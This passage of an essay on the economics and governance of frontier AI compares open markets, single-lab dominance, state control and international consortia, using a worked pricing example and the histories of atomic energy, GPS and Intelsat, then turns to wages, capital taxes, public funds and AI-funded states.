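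The rising cost of training is a reason to expect fewer labs, but not necessarily only one. Some people argue that a merger will happen anyway because training will become too expensive for more than one lab. Forethought replies that if revenue is more than double the cost of training, two labs can split it and still cover their costs. This is too optimistic, because competition also lowers prices. Suppose training costs $6 billion and a single lab would earn $15 billion after serving costs. Two labs charging the same prices as the single lab would get $7.5 billion each. If competition cut their combined earnings to $10 billion, each would get $5 billion and lose $1 billion.

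If one lab pulled far ahead, governments could limit its power without taking it over. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap API access to models close to its best, and to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing. Rivals could then stay close enough to compete. But the lab would gain less from a lead, so it might spend less on getting one.

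### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom's proposal would widen ownership and leave AGI development to companies. In one version, a single American corporation would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including those in countries the United States sees as rivals. No country could own more than a set share, such as 20%. The corporation would choose its products, prices and customers, but the US government could block sales it considered dangerous.

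The main purpose of wide ownership is to make seizure harder. If pension funds, wealthy Americans and foreign governments all held shares, many powerful people would lose money in a takeover. The company could also put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could capture everything. Bostrom suggests that American data centres could stop working unless enough foreign governments regularly sent coded approval. An American president might well see that as a threat to national security and a reason to seize the company sooner.

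Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be more inclusive than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom calculates 0.96 for a national project that every American owns equally and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, so both are extremely unequal. An American with no savings would have some influence over a national project as a voter, but none as a shareholder in the global model.

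Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control either. In a hypothetical example from Bostrom, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If the founders held all the 1,000-vote shares, and these made up 1% of the company's shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

The model has the advantage of needing few changes to get started. Much of the industry already works roughly this way, and Anthropic moved closer to it by selling shares to the public. It is harder to get governments to promise not to seize a successful company, and to keep that promise once the company becomes essential to national security.

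### An international consortium

Governments could instead build advanced AI together. One proposed model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that member countries fund and run jointly. Bostrom thinks an AI project like this would be fairer than an American one, but doubts that it could keep its secrets with staff from all over the world, or move as fast as a company. It would also need a lot of public money.

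Another model is Intelsat, an international satellite consortium whose members invested money, received returns and voted partly according to their investment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes a draft treaty for an AI version. The consortium would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing labs to develop AGI and ban frontier AI training outside the project.

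The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any release by itself, and so could any four founders together, such as Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the founders would have switches to shut the data centres down if the United States tried to take full control.

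Other countries could join by investing. Those that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get some shares and restricted API access. The rest would lose access to AI-related trade. A closed group would therefore control development, but it could still have customers almost everywhere. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group, hoping this would make China more willing to join. Taiwan would then have no founder's vote, even though TSMC, which is based there, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

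The United States would give up some control in return for money, talent and a more secure supply of chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the American share of that would still be over $500 billion. Other countries could also pressure Washington. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need. That would be risky because the Netherlands relies on the United States for defence, and MacAskill accepts that many of these demands are far outside what governments would consider today. They would become more realistic if leaders believed that whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else.

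A more modest option is an international body that inspects AI but doesn't build it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. Labs would keep their models and customers, and governments would need to share much less technology than in a joint project. The United States and China don't yet cooperate even to that extent. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

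## How would prices and access differ under each arrangement?

Imagine a model that does one kind of task, such as reviewing a contract, and uses $2 worth of chip time and electricity each time. Some customers would pay almost $20 for the finished task, and others would pay much less. The price in dollars at which customers want exactly *Q* tasks a day is

*P* = 20 − 0.1*Q*

At $15, customers want 50 tasks; at $10, they want 100; and at $2, they want 180. The numbers are invented, but they let us compare the arrangements for the same customers and costs.

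### Scarce compute and plentiful compute

Suppose there are only enough chips for 100 tasks a day, and each task costs $2 to run. Competing labs would charge $10, because at any lower price customers would want more tasks than the labs could supply. A single lab that controlled the model and all the chips would charge whatever earned it the most. At $10 it would sell 100 tasks and make $8 on each, or $800. At $11 it would sell 90 and make $9 on each, or $810. At $12 it would make $800 again. So it would charge $11 and leave a tenth of the chips idle.

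Monopoly raises the price by only 10% here because the chip shortage has already raised it so much. If there were only enough chips for 60 tasks, the monopolist and the competing labs would both charge $14.

Now suppose there are chips for 200 tasks. Competing labs would cut their prices to $2 and sell 180 tasks. The single lab would still charge $11 and sell 90, because selling more would mean lowering the price for everyone. Who owns the model therefore has little effect on price while compute is scarce, but a large effect once it is plentiful. An antitrust official who looked only at prices during a shortage could easily conclude that a monopoly was harmless. The $11 price assumes that customers have no good substitute, such as an open-weight model.

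The other arrangements need a few more assumptions. A state might reserve enough chips for itself to run 40 tasks and sell the rest at cost. A consortium might sell at cost, but only to members, who account for 30% of demand at every price. A lab might keep its best model in-house while rivals sell an older one that is worth $5 less per task to every customer.

The table shows the results. "Surplus" is what the tasks are worth to customers beyond the price they pay. The surplus figure for the state assumes that officials choose customers at random.

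| Arrangement | Price with chips for 100 tasks | Tasks sold | Surplus | Price with chips for 200 tasks | Tasks sold | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing labs | $10 | 100 | $500 | $2 | 180 | $1,620 |
| Single lab | $11 | 90 | $405 | $11 | 90 | $405 |
| Best model kept in-house | $5 | 100 | $500 | $2 | 130 | $845 |
| State keeps 40 tasks | $2 | 60 | $540 | $2 | 160 | $1,440 |
| Members-only consortium | $2 | 54 | $486 | $2 | 54 | $486 |

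During the shortage, customers as a group do about equally well under every arrangement, though they do best under the state, where the low price more than makes up for the smaller supply. The arrangements differ more in who gets served. Under competition, anyone willing to pay $10 gets the task done, while under the state two out of three requests fail, including some from customers who would have paid $19. Once compute is plentiful, customers gain more than three times as much from competition as from a monopoly or a closed consortium.

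The result for the lab that keeps its best model is less robust. Customers lose nothing in the shortage because the older model's price and value both fall by $5. But a trading firm might find the older model worthless, however cheap it was.

The consortium's members want 54 tasks at $2 each, so chips that could run 46 more sit idle even in the shortage, while outsiders get nothing. The consortium could sell those 46 tasks to outsiders for about $13.40 each and earn roughly $526 a day. It would need a strong reason to refuse, such as fear of what outsiders might do with the model.

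### Rationing or pricing

If the state has 60 tasks to sell at $2 each and customers want 180, it has to choose which requests to fill. The 180 tasks are worth between $2 and $20, or $11 on average, which is $9 above the price, so filling 60 by lottery yields a surplus of $540. The 60 most valuable tasks are worth between $14 and $20, or $17 on average, and would yield $900. The lottery loses $360 of surplus because it serves some people who barely want the task and turns away others who need it badly.

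Charging $14 would fix this by limiting use to the 60 most valuable tasks, but customers would keep only $180 of the $900, and the state would collect the other $720. Customers would need to get back at least half of that $720, perhaps through lower taxes or better services, to do as well as they did in the lottery.

Another remedy is to keep the lottery but let winners resell their access. A winner who valued the task at $5 could sell that access for about $14 to someone who valued it more. The whole $900 would be available again, though most of it would go to the winners. Resale is much less attractive if access is rationed for security, because an approved company could pass its access on to a hacker.

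Officials don't usually allocate access at random. They might favour hospitals, defence contractors or companies that lobby well. If they could recognise the most valuable tasks, they could get close to $900 even at a price of $2. If customers hired lawyers and lobbyists to compete for approval, part of the surplus would go to paying them.

Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of need when some people have much more money than others. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), compared a market price with equal rations for everyone. Weitzman measured need by how much someone would buy compared with other people on the same income. Equal rations go wrong by ignoring differences in need, while prices go wrong by giving more to people with more money. Weitzman's result is

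advantage of pricing = variation in need − variation in purchases caused by income

where each variation is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose people's needs typically differ from the average by 3 tasks and, at the market price, differences in income typically shift purchases by 4. The formula gives 9 − 16 = −7, so rationing gets more of the tasks to those who need them. If more chips halve the market price, the effect of income falls from 4 tasks to 2. The formula then gives 9 − 4 = 5, and pricing does better. So the case for rationing is strongest in a severe shortage, when the market price would be highest.

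Most revenue from AI models comes from businesses, whose bids reflect expected profits more than personal wealth. This probably makes prices a better guide to need than they are for food or medicine, but an advertising agency could still outbid a public hospital. Weitzman also assumed a fixed supply and left out what happens to the money buyers pay, though he warned that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

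A government could combine rationing with market pricing. India's ration shops sell households limited amounts of some goods at a fixed, subsidised price. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?* finds that a government interested only in efficiency would never use such shops, but one that cared about welfare might, to help poorer households and protect them from sudden price rises. A similar scheme for AI could give every customer a few tasks at $2 and charge the market price for the rest. It would be hard to run through an open API, because customers could open extra accounts to get more of the cheap tasks.

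### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. Suppose one task in 50 does $300 of damage to someone else, for example by helping a thief break into a bank account. That averages $6 per task. With plentiful chips, competing labs would create $1,620 of surplus and $1,080 of damage, for a net gain of $540. The single lab would produce a larger net gain of $675, because its customers' surplus and its own profit add up to $1,215 and its 90 tasks do only $540 of damage.

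Monopoly still isn't a good safety policy, because it prevents harmful tasks only by preventing half of all tasks. A filter that blocked only the harmful tasks would preserve nearly all of the $1,620. Even if it also blocked a tenth of legitimate tasks, more than $1,400 would remain. The comparison changes if filters fail often or a single misuse could be catastrophic.

The example also leaves out the value of the state's own 40 tasks. If competing labs sold all 100 tasks, those 40 would go to customers who valued them at $12 on average. If the state sold its other 60 tasks to the customers who valued them most, its own tasks would therefore have to be worth more than $12 each for society to be better off. If it used a lottery, they would have to be worth more than $21 each, which is more than any customer would pay. Finding a flaw in power grid software could easily be worth that much, but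 drafting a routine memo probably wouldn't be.

Prices also depend on the cost of chips. Suppose it costs $3 a day to own enough chips for one daily task. Competing labs would add chips only until the price fell to $5, at 150 tasks a day. A price of $2 would therefore last only while labs had more chips than they could profitably replace. A state that sold at $2 would have to pay for chips out of taxes. A consortium that planned only for its members would build enough chips for 45 tasks a day and charge members $5 per task, so it would have no idle chips to offer outsiders. The example also leaves out the cost of training the model, which would raise prices further in the long run.

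### Atomic energy, 1946–1973

From 1946 to 1954, American companies couldn't buy nuclear fuel at any price. *Nuclear Power* explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all the material needed for bombs and reactors, and barred private persons from owning the facilities for making or using it. Much of the technical information was also secret, according to EBSCO, so companies couldn't easily prepare to enter the industry later. Other countries couldn't get the information either.

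Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the government would exchange information about industrial uses of atomic energy once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive ones. Anthropic set a similar condition when it paused general releases until its filters improve.

Soviet progress seems to have mattered more than safeguards. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and *Atomic Energy Acts* argues that this made extreme secrecy obsolete and increased the United States' need for allies. Domestic politics also helped, as Republicans in Congress had long supported private ownership and had begun drafting changes to the law in 1950. TIME's *The Atom* reported that the commission itself wanted to let companies buy, lease or borrow fuel and build their own reactors.

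The government gave up control in stages. *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* let companies own reactors and use nuclear fuel, and gave them wider patent rights. But the commission still owned the fuel, and power companies had to lease it until Congress changed the rule in 1964. Private ownership of reactor fuel became compulsory in 1973, 27 years after the first Act had banned it.

A government could divide up AI in the same way. It might own a model's weights, or the largest data centres, and license several companies to sell access. Customers could have some choice even though the state controlled the most sensitive part. China's Kimi K3 also parallels the Soviet test, since a government has less reason to keep a technology from its own companies once a rival country has it.

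Two differences make a monopoly like the one of 1946 less likely for AI. The US government had built the nuclear programme itself, and there was no civilian industry yet. It is hard to say how much the eight-year ban hurt customers, since cheap nuclear electricity was probably a long way off anyway. If a government closed the public AI APIs, by contrast, businesses would lose services they already use every day. Enriched uranium is also much easier to keep scarce than a model's weights, because enrichment requires large, expensive plants, while anyone who steals the weights can copy them freely.

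### GPS, 1990–2000

The US government has always let civilians use its satellite navigation system, GPS, for free, but for ten years it deliberately made their signal worse. On 25 March 1990 it began altering the signals in a coded way that only authorised users could undo, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. Civilian receivers were then accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time. The error kept changing, so users couldn't quickly average it out.

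The government could adjust the size of the error. It cut the error to zero in September 1990 to support Operation Desert Storm, presumably because American troops were using civilian receivers, and restored it in July 1991. In 1996 the president announced a plan to end the practice by 2006.

President Clinton ended GPS Selective Availability at midnight on 1 May 2000. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that civilian accuracy should improve to 12 metres 95% of the time and to 6 metres half the time. A 100-metre error can put a driver on the wrong street, but a 12-metre one usually won't. People who already owned receivers got the improvement for free.

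GPS had more than 4 million users by then. According to the White House's *President Clinton* (2000), the market for GPS applications was worth $8 billion and would probably double in three years. The forecast doesn't show how much of that growth would come from the better signal, but it does suggest that GPS was already very useful to civilians, even with a signal about eight times less accurate than it could have been.

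The military could accept the end of degraded civilian GPS signals because it could now protect itself by degrading the signal only in one region, such as a war zone. Clinton (2000), in *Clinton halts degraded signals for civilian use of GPS*, said the decision followed a recommendation from the Secretary of Defense.

Fable 5.2 is a little like the old civilian GPS signal, and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 is like the signal for authorised users. Better filters could let a government restrict a few dangerous uses of AI without restricting everyone else, as regional degradation did for GPS.

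Until September 2007, users also had to trust the government not to bring the errors back. The government then decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that caused them. *Selective Availability* says this removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users around the world. A lab or government that controls an API can't easily make such a promise, because it can always change the software. Publishing a model's weights is probably the closest equivalent, though it covers only that model.

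The free price is the feature of GPS that applies least to AI. A satellite broadcasts the same signal whether one receiver or 4 million use it, so nobody has to pay or wait. In the contract example, the equivalent would be zero serving cost and unlimited capacity, and customers would take all 200 tasks for free. But each AI task uses chips that could have run another task, so a free frontier model would need rationing unless compute became extremely abundant.

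### Intelsat, 1964–2001

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium that inspired some proposals for a joint AI project, behaved very differently from the members-only consortium in the example. Its founding governments signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Germany and the Vatican, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

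Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes in Intelsat depended on use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. Important decisions also needed some support from other members. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. By then Intelsat's satellites covered every continent and had broadcast the 1969 moon landing to about half a billion people.

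Intelsat's prices fell steeply. *Commercial Satellite Communications* (Parthasarathy, 1976) reports that the annual charge for a telephone channel dropped from $32,000 in 1965 to $8,280 in 1976. *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson, 1988) puts the 1987 charge for a half-circuit, one end of a telephone link, at $370 a month on a five-year contract, or $4,440 a year. If the figures measure the same unit, as they seem to, the charge fell by 86% in 22 years before allowing for inflation. Parthasarathy, who was Intelsat's operations manager, also reported that service was available more than 99.9% of the time.

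Intelsat set its prices with a formula:

charge per channel = (running costs + depreciation + target return on capital) ÷ expected number of channels

The target return was 14% in 1976, so selling "at cost" included a healthy payment to the members who had invested. A consortium could pay for chips this way without relying on taxes. But the formula could also make customers pay for planning mistakes. Johnson found that members' traffic forecasts had a "striking tendency" to be too high, and the charges would include the cost of any unused satellites.

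The consortium was not the only cause of the fall in prices, because the technology was improving quickly. In *INTELSAT*, a mid-1980s defence of the organisation, Pelton says the cost of its capacity in orbit had fallen almost a hundredfold since 1965. Intelsat's charges had fallen about twentyfold after inflation. Spare satellites and unused capacity may explain some of the difference. Intelsat also faced competition from undersea cables throughout its history.

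Countries didn't have to join Intelsat to become customers. The preamble to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) repeats a United Nations principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. Pelton counted 110 members but 170 countries and territories with service. Even the Soviet Union, which had launched a rival system, used Intelsat without being a member.

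Intelsat charged every country the same for a given service. When competition from cables forced it to lower prices on busy routes, such as those across the Atlantic, its rules against price discrimination required it to lower them for poorer countries without cables too. This also made it harder for Intelsat to compete. In 1988 Johnson recommended that it charge less where customers had alternatives, and acknowledged that developing countries would generally pay more as a result.

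Low wholesale prices didn't necessarily make phone calls cheap. According to Pelton, Intelsat's charge was typically 8% or less of what the final customer paid for a complete circuit, and the rest went to national telephone companies and other costs. Call prices did fall over the years, from more than $10 a minute to less than $1, according to NASA.

American customers also had to buy through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States in Intelsat. In September 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided to let them buy directly from Intelsat, as 94 other member countries already did. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999), this would save them 10% to 71% of Comsat's rates. An AI consortium that sold access through one national company in each country could raise prices in the same way.

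Intelsat mainly excluded rival sellers. GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, explains that many of Intelsat's owners also regulated which satellite companies could operate in their countries. New systems had to go through a process meant to prevent significant economic harm to Intelsat. The United States licensed competing international systems only after President Reagan approved them in 1984, and at first it barred them from connecting to public telephone networks. Competition for telephone calls therefore came mainly from fibre-optic cables, which reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996.

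Competition eventually ended the consortium. Rivals complained about its immunity from lawsuits and its tax advantages, while its own members found that decisions among governments took too long. GAO's *Telecommunications* (July 1996) found that many developing countries worried they might lose basic services without a treaty organisation. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company (Hecker 2005, *Telecommunications*). A smaller intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's public-service obligations.

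Intelsat shows that a consortium led by the United States can serve outsiders on equal terms and keep cutting its prices. But its owners also used their power as regulators to hold back competitors for years, which is a reason to be careful about granting a consortium a monopoly. AI customers would have more to lose from such limits on competition than Intelsat's customers did, because several labs already compete to serve them. When Intelsat was founded in 1964, there was no satellite industry to shut down, and the US government thought the likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served only rich countries.

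Intelsat also had a reason to be generous that an AI consortium would lack, because every country that joined the network gave existing members more people to call. A law firm, by contrast, gains nothing when its competitors get the same AI model, and may lose clients to them. Intelsat's members also had little reason to worry that a customer would use a telephone channel to attack them. An AI consortium would therefore have stronger reasons to exclude outsiders, and might not treat them equally unless its founding treaty required it to.

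## Who would gain and who would lose under each arrangement?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent slightly more than its customers paid it, with much of the spending going to chips and data centres. Shareholders therefore made no profit on those sales, though their shares could still rise on hopes of later profits. Customers gained the difference between what the model's work was worth to them and what they paid for it. Some of the people who used to do that work may have lost pay.

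The table shows how each arrangement would probably divide these gains and losses.

| Arrangement | Users | Lab shareholders | Owners of chips and data centres | Workers | Governments and citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Low prices once chips are plentiful | Small profits after research costs | High profits in a shortage, ordinary ones later | Compete with cheap AI in every field it can do | Taxes from many companies |
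| Lab keeps its best model | Older models and finished products | Large profits if the lead lasts | Sell to a few powerful buyers | Compete with the lab's own businesses | Taxes from one very powerful company |
| Closed consortium | Members gain, outsiders may go without | Whatever return the members agree | Steady orders, mostly in member countries | Those in member countries face the best AI first | Member states share profits and votes |
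| State control | Approved users gain | Limited profits or a buyout | Depend on government orders | Officials can speed up or slow down replacement | The state gains money and power |

How users and shareholders fare depends largely on how many labs sell AI. Workers are affected more by what AI can do. A model that can replace a paralegal threatens paralegals' pay whoever owns it.

### How much innovators usually keep

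The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American businesses between 1948 and 2001 with their profits. Profits should have risen sharply with productivity if innovators had kept most of the gains, but Nordhaus concluded that they kept about 7% at first and that competition eroded about a fifth of this extra profit each year. After five years, they would keep just over 2% of that year's gains.

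If AI labs kept the same 2.2% share of the value they created, they would have to create about $4.5 trillion of value to earn $100 billion in extra profit, and nearly all of that value would go to other people. But the estimate is an average over half a century in which rivals could usually study a successful product and copy it. A lab that used its best model only in-house would be much harder to copy. The estimate also doesn't measure how the remaining 97.8% was divided among everyone else, or whether some of them ended up worse off.

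### What users say AI is worth

Surveys suggest that users have captured most of the gains from chatbots so far. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. They then calculated

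yearly consumer surplus = average monthly value × number of users × 12

With 115 million users, the total value was $172 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* put it at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

By comparison, consumers worldwide were expected to spend about $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. If all of that had come from Americans, users would still have received about 92% of the combined total. Slides by Collis give a figure of 93% for 2024.

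These percentages probably overstate users' share. They leave out labs' sales to businesses, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Three-quarters of the people surveyed had no paid subscription, and investors have been covering some of the cost of serving them. If labs had to make a profit on every user, part of this surplus would disappear.

The gains behind this average are also unequal. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Counted as $500 each, those refusals account for $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be higher, since some of those who refused might have held out for much more.

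The offers were hypothetical, so people may have overstated the payment they would want. The question also asked them to give up AI while everyone else kept it. A programmer might demand $500 because colleagues would get ahead, but mind much less if the whole office lost access. Adding up such answers overstates what society would lose if AI disappeared, though each answer may be a fair estimate of what one person loses when a lab or government cuts them off.

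### What chip owners and adopters keep

When chips are scarce, labs that rent them pass much of what customers pay on to the chips' owners.

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the gains to go to labs' suppliers and customers. Labs buy from companies with few or no rivals, such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, and sell to customers who can switch easily. The essay cites a projection that AI chips would take 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 production lines in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. TSMC and Nvidia have rationed orders instead of raising prices as far as they could, so some of the benefit goes to cloud companies that already have long contracts.

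Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead of competitors, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. Anthropic likewise spent its whole markup in the first half of 2026. But the markup was large, so customers' freedom to switch hadn't forced its prices down to cost.

Customers may also need to reorganise their work before they gain much from AI. A tax office could use a model to spot suspicious returns, but officials would still have to justify each decision and handle appeals. The United States has spent $27 billion since 2009 on a programme to digitise medical records, yet doctors spend about half their day filling in those records. Companies that reorganise well could keep much of the gain, at least until competitors learn to do the same.

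### Cheaper services and lower pay

A worker is also a customer, so cheap AI can help and hurt the same person. Roughly,

change in living standards = change in pay ÷ change in prices

If AI lowers the prices a paralegal pays by 20% and lowers the paralegal's pay by 10%, the paralegal can buy 12.5% more, because 0.9 ÷ 0.8 is 1.125. If prices fall by the same 20% but pay falls by half, the paralegal can buy 37.5% less. Someone who lives on dividends gets the lower prices without the pay cut.

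Competition between labs can hurt some workers by making AI cheaper. A person who would review a contract for $8 could keep the work if a single lab charged $11, but not if competing labs charged $2. A monopoly protects that job only by making every customer pay more. Taxing some of the customers' gains from lower prices and paying the worker directly would usually cost less, if a government were willing to do it.

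The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in software engineering and customer service fell 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The Stanford researchers attribute the drop to AI. But a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank found that entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI may have made an existing decline worse, but it is hard to tell by how much.

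### If machines could do every job

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would break the link between growth and wages. They say extra machines have historically made workers more valuable. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, their owners earn less on each one and the people who can swing them earn more. If robots could swing the hammers, more hammers would no longer raise the demand for people.

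Economists measure how easily machines replace workers with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of machines, companies use *s*% more machines per worker. In a standard model, if capital per worker grows *k*-fold, then

capital income ÷ labour income changes by a factor of *k*^((*s* − 1) ÷ *s*)

Suppose owners of capital receive a third of all income and workers two-thirds. How their shares change as capital grows depends on *s*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If *s* is 0.5, doubling the capital cuts the owners' share to 20%. If *s* is 2, a hundredfold increase in capital raises their share to 83%. Most estimates of *s* today are well below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI to push it far above 1.

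Ownership would then matter a great deal. On the Gini scale of inequality, American income before taxes and benefits scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and ownership of public shares more than 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle around 0.95, compared with a recorded high of 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. It could keep rising if the rich saved more and earned higher returns.

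Some worry that ordinary savers can't buy into the best investments, because private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which opened one such investment to savers, but people with no savings still can't buy any.

### Doubts about the zero-wage economy

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the share of income going to capital could rise a lot, but doubts it would reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or investment must remain profitable however much capital piles up. Shortages of land or energy could stop that. Rapid progress could too, because investors need higher returns when this year's chips will be obsolete next year.

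Workers can also get richer while their share of total income shrinks. In the example with *s* at 2, workers' share falls from 67% to 17%, but their pay quadruples because total income grows sixteenfold. That assumes extra capital is the only change. A new technology that lets machines do jobs only people could do before can cut pay directly, even in a growing economy.

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* makes two further objections. If robots can make everything people want, owning robots may matter less. And people may always want some things from other people, such as art and companionship. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later because people found new kinds of work.

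The farming comparison is reassuring only if there are still new jobs that people do better than machines. A preference for human artists won't support everyone unless customers have money to pay them. Even if goods were abundant, people with no wages or shares would need someone to give them an income. That could be cheap in a rich economy, but they would depend on whoever controlled the money.

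### Taxes

Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, which would take a larger share from bigger fortunes, though they accept that it would discourage saving and slow growth. Albrecht argues that such a tax would hurt workers during the transition, because they would have fewer machines to work with and so earn less. Both could be right about different periods. A capital tax reduces wages while they still depend on investment, but if people eventually earn almost nothing from work, there would be few wages left to reduce and governments would have little besides capital to tax.

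If only one country raised its tax on capital, it could lose much of that capital. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor reinvests all profits in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after nearly a decade. At a 100% return, which they think full automation might make possible, this would take one year.

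Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad, but they generate only about 5% of world income, so taxes on them can't replace taxes on other capital for now.

Governments also have to choose what to tax. Leicht prefers corporate income tax to taxes on tokens or public shareholdings, according to a summary of an interview by Reed (2026). A profit tax would have raised little or nothing from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when its costs exceeded its revenue. A 5% tax on its sales would have raised about $800 million, but customers would probably have paid some of that through higher prices. A tax on all companies' profits could raise money from businesses that gain from using AI as well as from the labs.

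### Public funds, wider shareholding and the Windfall Clause

A public fund gives citizens a share of AI profits without giving the government control of a lab. The amounts would be small at today's prices. OpenAI's suggested gift of up to 5% of its shares was worth at most $42.5 billion in June, or about $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would get $5 a year. If OpenAI's value rose twentyfold, to $17 trillion, the payment would be $100 a year from a 5% stake or $1,000 from a 50% stake. The fund would pay most if AI companies did very well, which may be when workers most needed the money.

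Bostrom's proposal for wide share ownership would help people with savings more than people without them. Governments could spread ownership further by giving every child some shares. Trammell and Patel suggest "baby bonuses" and rules that let small savers pool their money to invest in fast-growing companies. They argue that giving people capital, not just income, would also spread power.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI labs would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on yearly profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a lab that made $1 trillion in profit in a year would give away about $9 billion, and one that made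 $3 trillion about $370 billion.

Such a promise costs little today because few shareholders expect trillion-dollar profits soon, which makes it easier to persuade labs to sign. But a company that became that rich might have enough influence to escape its promise. A tax has the same weakness to some extent, although a government can use courts and police to collect it.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

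Public ownership could bring in more money than any of these schemes, since the state would receive all the profit. Alternatively, the state could give up that profit to keep prices low. Public ownership could also make the government less dependent on its citizens, a danger Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. Today most governments need people to work and pay taxes, which gives officials a reason to provide schools, hospitals and roads. A state funded by AI profits could neglect all three without losing revenue.

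The argument draws on research on oil states. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of work linking oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth. But oil doesn't always have these effects. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary people, with Norway, which uses its own to pay for public services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, so its citizens could demand a share.

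AI profits also differ from oil profits in two ways, with opposite effects on how much a state needs its people. An oilfield can keep producing without innovation, while an AI lab has to keep improving its model or lose customers. That should force a state to look after at least its researchers and engineers. But oil states still need soldiers, teachers and clerks, and advanced AI could replace many of them.

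Even if AI companies are privately owned, a government that gets most of its revenue by taxing a few of them may care more about those companies than about voters. One safeguard would be to pay AI profits directly to citizens and make the government tax some of the money back, so that it would still have to persuade people to pay for its plans. But a ruler who doesn't face elections could cancel the payments, so the safeguard works only while citizens have other ways to resist.

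Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power because they could cause serious disruption, even if the economy no longer needs their work. They compare this to exercise, which people now get at the gym because their jobs no longer provide it. They leave it to future institutions to work out how citizens could have enough disruptive power to make rulers listen, but not enough to destroy society.

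### Using AI to seize power

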